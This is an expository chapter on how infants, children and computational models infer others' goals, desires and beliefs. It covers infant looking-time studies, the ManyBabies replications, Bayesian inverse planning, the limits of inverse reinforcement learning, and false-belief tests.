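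Gergely, Csibra and two colleagues tested the idea on 12-month-olds in 1995. The infants watched an animation in which a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once the infants had habituated, the experimenters removed the rectangle. In one test event the small circle made the same jump with nothing in its way, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new.

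A control group habituated to the same jump, but with the rectangle off to one side, where it blocked nothing. These infants looked about equally at the two test events. Both groups had seen the jump before, so familiarity alone cannot explain the difference between them. The control group had seen the agent jump for no reason, so they had no grounds to expect it to be efficient.

In 2003, Csibra and colleagues tested whether infants infer an unseen obstacle from an agent's movement. An agent jumped on its way to a goal, and a screen hid whatever it was jumping over. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the screen was removed and there was no obstacle, but nine-month-olds did not. The older infants seem to have inferred from the jump that the screen hid an obstacle.

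### A hand that changes its target

Amanda Woodward (1998) tested whether infants see a reaching hand as directed at a particular object. Infants watched a person repeatedly reach for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In the test events, the hand moved either along a new path to the same toy or along the old path to the other toy.

In this test, nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the old path to a new toy, and so did six-month-olds in a later experiment. Five-month-olds showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

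In a control condition, a rod about the size of an arm touched the toy in the same way, but infants did not find a change of toy more interesting than a change of path. In a 1999 study, Woodward had a person drop the back of her hand onto the toy instead of grasping it, and again infants did not respond more to the change of toy. The hand drew attention to the toy in both studies, so attention alone does not explain why infants cared which toy it grasped.

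### How much an agent wants something

Someone who will cross a street for a biscuit wants it more than someone who will cross only a room. Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke (2017) tested whether 10-month-olds reason this way. In their animations, an agent jumped a low barrier but not a medium one to reach one target, and a medium barrier but not a high one to reach another.

Suppose the barriers cost the agent 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, and that it acts only when the reward R is greater than the cost. Its choices then imply

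1 < R(first target) < 2 < R(second target) < 3

so it must want the second target more. The agent had reached each target equally often, so infants could not get this answer by counting. When the barriers were gone and the agent could go to either target, the infants looked longer if it chose the first one.

The result was the same when the effort depended on the width of a gap or the steepness of a slope, so infants were not responding only to tall barriers. They may have weighed effort against reward, as adults do in formal models of goal inference. They could also have used a simpler rule, that agents prefer whatever they work harder to get. Either way, they would be inferring a hidden preference from visible effort, and these experiments do not show which method they used.

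### Does reaching teach infants about goals?

Infants begin to reach for and grasp objects at around four or five months, close to the age at which Woodward's effect appears, so they may learn what a reach is for by reaching. Spelke defends the rival view that infants already have abstract concepts of goal and cost, and apply them as soon as they can tell what an action achieves.

The best evidence that infants learn about goals by reaching for things themselves comes from infants of about three months, who cannot yet pick things up. In 2005, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham put Velcro mittens on some of them for a few minutes, so that they could lift soft toys by batting at them. These infants then looked longer when another person changed the target of her reach, while infants without the training did not.

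Skerry, Carey and Spelke used the mittens in 2013 to test whether infants expect reaches to be efficient. Infants who had picked up objects with the mittens during training looked longer when a person took a needlessly indirect route to an object, but infants who hadn't succeeded in picking anything up did not. The training involved no obstacles, so it could not have taught the infants how to reach around one. The researchers suggested that infants already expect agents to be efficient, and that the training helped them recognise the goal.

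Mitten training gives infants practice at moving their arms, but it also shows them that toys move when a hand touches them. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) gave three-month-olds only the second kind of information. Across five experiments, 152 infants watched people reach for objects directly or by a needlessly long route. When the person only picked the object up, the infants had no strong preference for either reach. When the person's touch changed the object's state, they looked longer at the inefficient reach. This preference disappeared if a short gap in space and time separated the reach from the change, so the infants seem to have cared whether the hand caused the change.

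Untrained infants may also fail Woodward's test because they have too little evidence. A person who keeps reaching for the toy on the left might want the toy or might want to reach that place. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) found that three-month-olds did not assume the person wanted the toy. But they learned that she wanted a particular object if she reached for it wherever it was, and that she wanted a particular place if she reached there whatever it held. If this is right, reaching for things may teach infants which goals are common, but they don't need that experience to have the idea of a goal.

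Liu and Almeida (2023), in *Knowing before doing*, reviewed two decades of research on infants too young to reach and ran a mega-analysis, which pools individual infants' data instead of each study's average result. They analysed tests about goals separately from tests about physical constraints, and tried to explain why infants only sometimes need mitten training. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, cite this work when they allow that mitten training may help by teaching infants about objects and causes, rather than through the movement itself.

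That is a notable concession, because Andrew Meltzoff has long argued that infants understand others by analogy with themselves. In *New research on babies' understanding of others' motor actions*, from the University of Washington's Institute for Learning & Brain Sciences, he describes infants who had more trouble understanding other people's grasps when they temporarily could not use their own hands to make different grips. The restriction might also have distracted them, but the result suggests that infants' own movements help them understand at least the details of an action. A critical review, *Human infants' perception and understanding of others' actions*, points out that actions involve more than goals. Infants may need little experience to see that someone is reaching for something, but more to tell from the person's grip which object they are reaching for.

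### Helpers and hinderers

An infant who can infer goals might also prefer characters who help others achieve them. This preference would be an early example of a value that depends on a hidden variable, because the same push can help or hinder another character depending on what that character wants.

In a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. On some trials a helper then pushed it up from below, and on others a hinderer pushed it down from above. When an experimenter offered the infants both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

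Damian Scarf and colleagues objected in 2012 that the climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants may simply have liked the character they associated with bouncing. Spelke objects that understanding help requires combining the core systems for agents and for social beings, which she thinks infants cannot do until about ten months. The helper moves up the hill as the climber does, so a younger infant might prefer it for imitating the climber without understanding that it is helping.

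In *Core morality?* (2023), Hamlin replies that infants do understand social goals at that age. In a 2015 experiment, she showed infants of 6 to 10 months the same pushes, but varied whether the climber's eyes pointed toward the top of the hill. Only infants who saw the climber looking at the top preferred the character that pushed it up. The other infants saw the same imitation, so imitation cannot explain the preference.

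*Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo and Spelke, 2023) reports four experiments that separated helping from other friendly cues. In one, eight-month-olds had evidence that a character wanted either to open a particular box or to get a particular toy. One new character then helped with that goal, while another did what would have helped with the other goal. The infants preferred the one that helped, even when it imitated the first character less closely. If the preference is reliable, this result from Spelke's own laboratory is some of the best evidence against her account.

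### The ManyBabies replication

The fourth ManyBabies project, which Hamlin helped to lead, tested infants' preference for helpers on a much larger scale. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025), 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants. The analysis included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. All the laboratories used the same films of the hill. Some infants saw characters push a climber, and others saw them push an inanimate object.

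| Study | Age | Infants | Chose the character that pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin and colleagues, 2007 | 10 months | 16 | 88% |
| Hamlin and colleagues, 2007 | 6 months | 12 | 100% |
| *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* | 14–16 months | 32 | 50% |
| ManyBabies 4, climber | 5.5–10.5 months | 567 in both conditions | 49% |
| ManyBabies 4, inanimate object | 5.5–10.5 months | 567 in both conditions | 56% |

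Neither ManyBabies figure differed significantly from chance, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. If the infants were divided about evenly between the two conditions, each figure had a margin of error of about plus or minus six percentage points, so a true preference close to the one reported in 2007 would have been obvious. Poor preparation is not an obvious cause of the earlier failure with 32 infants either, because Hamlin gave detailed advice for that replication, as *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* describes.

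Michael Frank (2024), who co-authored the study, sets out two ways to read the result in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4*. The first is that the original finding may have been a false positive, or that infants may have been responding to something other than helping. The second is that the effect may be real but these films failed to produce it, perhaps because they moved too fast. The study tested many infants but used only one set of films, and in an earlier ManyBabies project the testing method affected the results more than the population did. Frank finds little comfort in the second reading, since it means that many experts working together could not design films that reliably produce the effect.

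*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis that followed the failed replication, supports a real but smaller preference for kinder characters. It combined 181 results from studies of helping, comforting and fairness, with 4,036 infants aged up to 32 months. Infants chose the kinder character 64% of the time (95% confidence interval 61% to 68%). Larger studies found smaller effects, and results depended on whether infants watched a live show or a film.

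In a study of 16 infants, at least 13 must choose the helper for the result to be significant. If the true figure is 64%, the chance of that is only about 12%, so a literature full of significant results from studies this small is suspicious. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Margoni and Surian found signs of publication bias and thought the results of 16-infant experiments suggested that some failures had gone unpublished. The newer analysis includes unpublished studies and detected no such bias, but pooling studies cannot correct a flaw that many of them share.

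The hill films are now weak evidence that infants prefer helpers. The remaining evidence comes from other scenarios, few of which have been tested on this scale. The failure to find a preference is only weak evidence against infants representing goals, because an infant could understand what both characters were doing and not care which one to pick up. Recordings of infants' brain activity are consistent with this. In a scenario about opening a box, infants' responses to helpers and hinderers differed in a component of brain activity associated with social processing, but there was no evidence that infants were more ready to approach one than the other.

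### Infants and machine learners

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns experiments like Woodward's and Gergely's into a test for machines. A program watches short animations of simple shapes moving around a grid, then sees one ending that fits the agent's earlier behaviour and one that does not. It passes if its predictions are further off for the second ending, which is how the test measures surprise. The deep-learning models tested, which had to learn about agents from examples, did not show infant-like reasoning.

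Stojnić and colleagues later showed the animations to 11-month-olds. The infants expected agents to pursue objects rather than places and to move efficiently. The neural networks again failed to match the infants.

A program with more built-in structure did much better. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes the program, which assumes that agents have goals and preferences and act more or less efficiently. It estimates these for each agent from a few examples, and it reached near-perfect accuracy on most of the tasks.

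This suggests that a few assumptions about agents are enough to pass the tests, as Gergely and Csibra's theory would predict. It does not show that infants make the same calculations, or that a machine has to start with these assumptions. The networks that failed in 2021 were small and had learned from a narrow set of animations, so we can't infer from their failure what the much larger systems built since then can learn.

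## Computing goals, desires and beliefs from behaviour

If agents pursue their goals efficiently, an observer can work back from an action to the probability of each goal. Psychologists call this inverse planning, because the observer starts from the actions and asks which goals would have made them a reasonable plan. The wife who inferred her husband's mood from his smile also ran a generative model backwards, but her model linked moods directly to smiles. Inverse planning needs a model that computes what a person with a given goal would do.

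### The calculation

The observer goes through four steps:

1. List the goals the agent might have, and give each a prior probability.
2. For each goal, work out how good each available action would be for an agent who had it.
3. Turn those values into the probability that the agent would take each action.
4. Apply Bayes' rule to the action the agent actually took.

The third step has to allow for mistakes, since people do not always choose the best action. Most models use the softmax rule, under which better actions are more likely but none is impossible:

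P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g))

Here s is the agent's situation, g is the goal and a is the action. Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a, meaning the reward the agent can expect minus the costs still to come. The sum runs over every available action a′. The number β sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher value. With β = 0 it chooses at random, and with a very large β it almost always takes the best action.

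Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the goal, with the sum running over every goal g′ on the list:

P(g | a, s) = P(a | s, g) P(g) / Σ P(a | s, g′) P(g′)

Suppose a walker comes to a fork, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to be heading for A or B. Turning left would leave her 2 steps from A and 4 from B, and turning right would do the reverse. Each step costs 1, the two goals are equally rewarding, and β is 1. If she wants A, the probability that she turns left is

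e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.018) = 0.88

If the walker wants B, the probability that she turns left is 0.12. When she turns left, the probability that she wants A rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A second, independent choice of the same kind raises it to 0.98. With β at 0.5, she would choose more carelessly, so the first turn would be weaker evidence of what she wants and would raise the probability only to 0.73.

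The list can include more complicated desires than a single destination. Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, built desires out of simple goals joined by "and", "or" and "then", such as wanting coffee and milk, or else tea, and then a scone. Suppose someone visits place A and then place C on two days, and the reverse order would have been just as short. If she wants to visit both in any order, she has a 50% chance of choosing this order each day, and a 25% chance of choosing it on both days. If she wants A and then C, the chance is close to 100%. The evidence therefore favours the ordered desire by about four to one.

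Thirty-three people judged 19 such cases, and their ratings correlated at 0.92 with the model's. A simpler model, which only checked whether a desire fitted the actions and preferred short descriptions, reached 0.80. But participants rated only the three desires that the full model ranked highest in each case, so the study could not detect desires that people might have thought of but the model missed.

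People sometimes infer mental states without seeing the action. They may take a chewed pencil as a sign that someone was anxious, or an open door as a sign that someone left in a hurry. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, present a model that first reconstructs what the person did and then infers their mental state. The model fitted people's judgements better than one that relied on simple cues.

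### The food-truck study

Desires alone do not explain what people do, because people also act on their beliefs. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have wanted a book and thought the library was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed the book badly enough to try. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the night drop box.

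Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested how people infer beliefs and desires in such cases. Participants watched animations of a hungry student leaving his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

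Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. An observer who assumed his favourite was the truck he ended up at would get this wrong.

The inference has to consider desires and beliefs together. Suppose the Korean truck is right outside his office, and the walk round the building costs c each way. He values Mexican food at M and Korean food at K, has no interest in Lebanese food, and thinks there is a probability p that the Mexican truck is in the far spot. Going to look is worth pM + (1 − p)(K − c) − c, and eating at once is worth K. He should therefore look if

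p(M − K + c) > 2c

If c is 2, a student who values Mexican food 3 more than Korean food will look for the Mexican truck only if he is more than 80% sure it is there, while one who values it 38 more will look if he is more than 10% sure. An observer cannot tell from the walk alone which kind of student he is. The observer learns more from his return, because he would have stayed if he had gone round the building for Lebanese food.

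The researchers' model makes this inference for each set of desires and beliefs the student might have. For a single action, its formula is:

P(b₀, b₁, d, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

Here s is the situation, o is what the student sees, b₀ and b₁ are his beliefs before and after seeing it, d is his desires and a is his action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the prior probability of a situation, a set of desires and some initial beliefs. It then multiplies this by three probabilities: that the student would see what he does from where he stands, that he would change his beliefs accordingly, and that he would then act as he did. The probability of his action follows the softmax rule.

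Sixteen participants watched 73 animations and rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. In a second experiment, 176 people saw the paths of someone looking for a food cart and had to work out where each cart was. They knew which carts he preferred and that some might be closed.

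Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings for scenarios that the researchers had not used to set the model's parameters.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
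| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A student who knows where every truck is has no reason to look round a building and come back, so the model that assumes he knows this cannot explain the most revealing paths. If walking takes no effort, he gives up nothing by passing a nearby truck, and the detour is little evidence of what he hoped to find. The movement model learned from the ratings how strongly to associate walking towards a spot with wanting or expecting what was there. It did badly on desires, partly because no one can walk towards a truck that is not on campus.

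The evidence that people reason about minds comes from the desire ratings and the cart experiment, in which the researchers asked only about locations. The belief ratings do not show this, because the movement model predicted them as well as the full model did. In one path from the cart experiment, the person looks at the north spot, goes on to the west spot, then returns north. Participants inferred that his favourite cart was in the west but closed, and that his second choice was in the north. If the west spot had held his least favourite cart, he would have gone on to check the east.

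The high correlation for desires also depends less on fine detail than it seems to. The animations fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual animations no longer correlated significantly with the desire ratings (r = 0.07). The model got the seven broad patterns right, which is still an achievement because no one had designed it separately for each one.

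The researchers also left out five animations in which the student's path made no sense on any combination of beliefs and desires. People may have views about such a student too, but the model cannot predict them. The 2017 experiment also does not seem to be an independent replication of the 2011 one, because both papers describe 17 participants from the same university, six women and eleven men, with one man excluded for misunderstanding the instructions.

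### Reward minus cost

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that even young children understand other people in this way. On their account, children assume that people choose whatever gives them the greatest utility, meaning the reward they expect minus the cost they expect to pay:

U = R − C

This is a theory of how people think others decide, so it could be right even if people often decide differently.

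Weighing value against effort explains why some choices reveal more than others. Suppose a child thinks that a toy could be worth anything from 0 to 10 to her friend, with every value equally likely, and that the friend will fetch it only if it is worth more than the effort. If the effort is 2 and the friend goes, the toy's value must lie between 2 and 10, or 6 on average. If the effort is 8 and the friend still goes, the average rises to 9. If the friend refuses, the average is 1 when the effort is 2 but 4 when the effort is 8, so after the second refusal the friend may still like the toy fairly well.

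In one experiment, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children said that the puppet preferred crackers, which they could not have concluded just by counting its choices, because it had chosen each once.

In another experiment, the children knew that one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and that another liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. When the researchers asked which puppet could not climb, the children chose the one that preferred crackers, though neither had tried to climb. They may have worked out that this puppet took the cookies because the climb was too hard for it. They could also have picked the puppet that hadn't got the snack it preferred, without thinking about how hard the climb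 was.

The method can also reveal what someone knew. Four-year-olds saw two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and then one puppet said "yuck". The children understood that this puppet had probably never eaten a rambutan before. People choose the option they expect to be more rewarding, and someone who knows a food is less likely to be wrong about it.

Two-year-olds may consider how hard it would be for someone to help when judging how nice they are. They watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another succeed only after several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children still preferred to play with the skilled puppet, but said the clumsy one was nicer. A comparison group who had not seen the refusals thought the skilled puppet was nicer, so the first group's answer did not simply reflect a liking for the clumsy one.

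In these tests, children reason about costs, rewards and experience, but do not have to infer both a belief and a desire from the same path. Richardson, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, gave 103 children aged three to six, and 54 adults, a version of the food-truck task. A hungry cartoon rabbit knocks three fruits off a tree. One lands in view, and two roll behind a wall, where one of them falls out of the scene. In the hardest condition, the rabbit passes the visible fruit, looks behind the wall, and comes back to eat the visible one, so it must have been looking for the missing fruit.

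The researchers compared the answers with three models. One assumes the rabbit's favourite is whatever it ends up with. Another includes the rabbit's desires and the effort its path takes, and the third also includes its beliefs.

| Age | Final choice | Desires and costs | Desires, costs and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 5–6 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Adults | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

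Each correlation rests on only 18 numbers, so the small differences within a row mean little. The trend across ages is more convincing, and in the hardest condition older participants were significantly more likely to name the missing fruit as the favourite. Most three- and four-year-olds chose the fruit the rabbit ate. They may not have thought about the rabbit's beliefs, or they may have found it hard to ignore such an obvious outcome. Children of that age may also not expect every detour to have a reason.

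### Plans that go wrong

The softmax rule treats mistakes as independent, so it badly misleads an observer when several mistakes share a cause, as real ones often do. Suppose the walker wants to reach A but has misremembered the map, and turns right at five forks like the one above. With β = 1, each turn multiplies the odds that she wants B by 7.4, so after five turns the observer puts the odds at about 22,000 to 1, mistaking a single memory error for a strong desire.

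An observer who allows for mistakes in the plan itself is more cautious. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone heading for A plans to turn right every time, and a 95% chance that someone heading for B does. The same five turns then make the probability of B 95%. More right turns would not raise it, because they all follow from one plan.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built a model of this kind in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. The agent in their model considers a limited number of possible future positions, heads for the most promising one, and plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens. The observer starts with many guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the observer extends the guesses that match its actions and drops those that don't.

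The researchers tested the model on a maze with locked doors, three gems, and keys that each work only once. In one example, an agent uses its only key on the first of two doors between it and the blue gem, and can't open the second. The model still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. An observer who looked only at what the agent achieved would have no reason to think so.

Eight people judged which gem the agent wanted on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the model's, but at only 0.51 with those of a softmax model, even though the researchers had let the softmax model use the paths in advance to prepare. The softmax model went wrong when agents turned back, because it treats undoing an earlier move as a fairly likely slip, while a careful observer takes it as a sign that the agent has changed its plan.

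Eight people are too few for a firm conclusion about how people in general judge failed plans. The model also worked on games played by five real players, picking the right gem out of three 79% of the time after seeing three-quarters of each path. But it covers only mistakes that come from not looking far enough ahead. Someone who gives in to temptation or fears losses too much makes other mistakes, and the observer needs a different model of planning for each.

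### What behaviour cannot reveal

Better models of planning still leave some ambiguity. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of recovering someone's rewards from their behaviour, and computer scientists have worked out what would stay unknown even after unlimited observation.

A person's actions do not reveal the scale of her desires. In the softmax rule, β and Q appear only as a product, so doubling every reward and cost while halving β predicts exactly the same actions. If each step cost the walker 2 and her β were 0.5, she would still turn left 88% of the time when she wanted A. She could care a lot and choose carelessly, or care less and choose carefully. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this kind of ambiguity unproblematic because it does not change the order of her preferences. That is true for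 anyone who only wants to help her, but someone who has to choose between helping her and helping another person needs to know which of them cares more, and their choices alone will not settle it.

Different combinations of reward and cost can also explain the same behaviour. A man who walks to a café every morning may value the coffee at 10 and the effort of the walk at 4, or the coffee at 8 and the effort at 2. His utility is 6 in both cases. He may even enjoy the walk and put up with the coffee. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that any behaviour has several such explanations, and suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding. A dissociation test would help. If he still walks there on a day when he knows the café is shut, he probably isn't going for the coffee.

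Even if the observer knows β, exactly how actions lead to outcomes, and how much less the person values later rewards, two different sets of rewards can still produce the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves exactly when this happens under the softmax rule. The sets may differ in two ways, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues defined in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

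One is potential shaping, which adds rewards that always cancel out. If Φ(s) is any number attached to state s, and γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later, the new reward for moving from s to s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for the town square and 0 everywhere else. A woman with these extra rewards gains 9 on entering the square, loses 1 for each step she stays there, and loses 10 on leaving. If she walks straight through, the loss of 10 comes one step after the gain and is discounted to 9, so the total is zero. The total is also zero however long she stays, even forever. She would therefore walk about town exactly like a woman who felt nothing about the square, and no observer could learn from her movements that she loves arriving there and hates leaving.

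The other difference concerns outcomes that the person cannot choose between. If a raffle ticket always brings a hat or an umbrella with equal probability, buying it reveals only their average value. Unless the buyer can also choose one of the prizes directly, he would behave the same way whether they were worth 4 and 6 to him or 0 and 10. Outcomes that no action can bring about could have any value. This is the mathematical version of Wentworth's point about people whom one's choices never affect.

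Skalse and colleagues note that such gaps do not matter if every remaining set of rewards leads to the same decision. An observer who wants only to predict where the woman will walk can ignore the town square. Not knowing the values of impossible outcomes is more dangerous, because those values start to matter once the outcomes become possible. For example, an observer who has watched a man only where he could harm no one has learned nothing about how much he would mind doing harm.

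Armstrong and Mindermann's own result is more troubling, because it drops the assumption that the observer knows how the person plans. They describe a person as a pair, a reward function R and a planner p that turns rewards into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function at all there is some planner that would produce it. The man who walks to the café might fit any of these descriptions:

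- He wants nothing, and his planner sends him to the café whatever he wants.
- He values each step he takes for its own sake, and always takes the most rewarding one.
- He hates each step he takes, and always chooses the worst option.

Each predicts his behaviour perfectly. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule them out, because any correct description must contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, and these contain almost nothing else. A sensible description must also separate what he wants from the mistakes he makes, which takes more information. Reversing both parts of a sensible description, so that he wants the opposite of what he seems to want and is as bad as possible at getting it, adds almost no complexity.

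Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. That length depends on the programming language, so their argument is only partly formal and holds for languages they consider reasonable. They assume that the observer already knows what the man would do in every situation, so the argument does not depend on a lack of evidence. Asking him what he wants would not help if the observer treats his answer as more behaviour to explain.

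Inverse planning avoids the problem by assuming a planner in advance, such as the softmax rule or a limited search, so its conclusions are only as reliable as that assumption. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may be close to rational when they walk to get food, and that observers go wrong when they expect the same rationality elsewhere, such as in decisions about money.

People usually agree about which of someone's actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share some assumptions about one another that they could not have derived from behaviour alone. One of these may be the expectation that agents act efficiently, which infants show by their first birthday.

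## Beliefs and feelings attributed to others, across ages and cultures

The hungry student's detour past the Korean truck made sense only given what he thought was behind the building. Children learn to take such beliefs into account during the preschool years, earlier in some countries than in others. Psychologists have disagreed for two decades about whether infants can already do this.

### Maxi's chocolate

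Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the standard false-belief test in 1983. In it, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

A child who tracks only where the chocolate is and what Maxi wants will say he will look in the drawer. To answer "the cupboard", she needs a separate variable for where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, and it must stay the same when the chocolate is moved without him seeing. If Maxi had watched the move, both variables would have the same value, and her answer would not show which one she had used. Researchers also ask her where the chocolate is now and where Maxi put it, to check that she followed the story.

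A child could still get the right answer by a simpler rule, such as that people look for things where they left them. Another version of the test rules this out because Mary, the person the child is asked about, hasn't left anything anywhere. The child opens a crayon box, finds sweets inside, and says what Mary, who has never looked in the box, will think it contains.

It is harder to rule out that children pass by assuming that people who don't know something get it wrong. With only two places to look, a child who expects Maxi to choose wrongly because he doesn't know where to look also answers that he will look in the cupboard. William Fabricius and colleagues reported in 2010 that many children who passed the false-belief test failed when the character's belief was true, which suggested that they did not understand belief at all. Nese Oktay-Gür and Hannes Rakoczy later argued that the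 true-belief question confuses children because it is odd to ask something so obvious.

### The age of success

Psychologists call the everyday understanding of mental states a theory of mind. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, combined 178 studies of the false-belief test. In their main analysis, the share of correct answers p depends on age in months:

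ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age

Children answered correctly 33% of the time at three years, 50% at 44 months and 81% at five years. Those younger than about three and a half did significantly worse than chance because they expected Maxi to go where the chocolate really was.

Some versions of the task are easier. At the age when half the answers are usually correct, about 66% are correct if the mother moves the chocolate to trick Maxi or if the child moves it herself, and 68% if someone has eaten the chocolate, so that there is no real location to distract the child. Children do equally well whether Maxi is a doll or a person, and whether the question is about what he will think, say or do. Even with the most helpful features combined, children did better than chance only from 40 months.

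Children were no better at reporting their own past beliefs than at reporting other people's beliefs. A three-year-old who has just found sweets in a crayon box will often say that she expected sweets all along. If children learned about beliefs by noticing their own and attributing similar ones to others, they should have reported their own correctly first.

Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta-Analysis*, object that these results tell us little about the mechanisms behind theory of mind. Alan Leslie has long held that young children already have the concept of belief but struggle to set aside what they know to be true when they answer the test question. The meta-analysis counts against the simplest version of this idea, that three-year-olds fail only because the standard test is confusing. But a general ability that matures slowly could produce the same age trend on every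 version of the test.

### Claims about infants

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds could pass a false-belief test that used no words. Infants watched a woman put a toy watermelon slice in one of two boxes. When the slice moved to the other box without her seeing, they looked longer if she then reached for its real location than if she reached for where she had left it. Paulus criticised the experiment's assumptions.

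Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra tested 25-month-olds in 2007 by measuring where they looked before anyone acted. A puppet hid a ball in one of two boxes while a woman watched from behind a panel with two windows. She then reached through the window above the box that held the ball. After the children had learned this routine, she turned away and the puppet removed the ball from the scene. When she turned back, 17 of the 20 children looked first at the window above the box where she should have thought the ball was. Since the ball was gone, they could not simply have been looking at its real location. Researchers later reported similar anticipation in apes.

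Attempts to replicate such results have mostly been disappointing. Kulke (2018) tried to replicate four influential tests of anticipatory looking with their original films and procedures. Only one replicated reliably, and it no longer did once the team removed a flaw in the design. Two laboratories also failed to replicate the 2007 experiment, despite a larger sample and help from some of its original authors. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, followed children from two to four years old. The children anticipated actions from a person's goal, but the evidence that they also used false beliefs was mixed.

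Some of the tests had a more basic problem, because many participants did not anticipate the actor's movements even in the opening trials, when she had no false belief and only had to fetch the object. This happened in a 2018 replication attempt by Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, and in several others. If participants don't look ahead at all, their gaze can't show what they think the actor believes.

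### ManyBabies 2

The second ManyBabies project brought together researchers who ran the original studies and researchers who had failed to replicate them. They made new films to solve this problem, and first tested whether people distinguish someone who knows from someone who does not, which is a simpler question than false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

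In the films, one animated character chases another. The runaway enters a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of the two lower ends, and hides in the box beside it. The chaser follows. While the chaser is out of sight in the tunnel, a participant who understands the chase should look at the exit near the runaway's box. In pilot studies, 68% of toddlers' first looks and 69% of adults' went to the correct exit.

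After four such trials, the runaway leaves the first box and hides in the other one. In one condition, the chaser sees every move. In the other, the chaser leaves through a door after the runaway enters the tunnel and returns once the runaway is in the second box. For the next four seconds, the researchers recorded where participants looked. People who track what the chaser knows should look more at the correct exit when the chaser saw the runaway hide than when it did not.

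The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not distinguish the two conditions as predicted.

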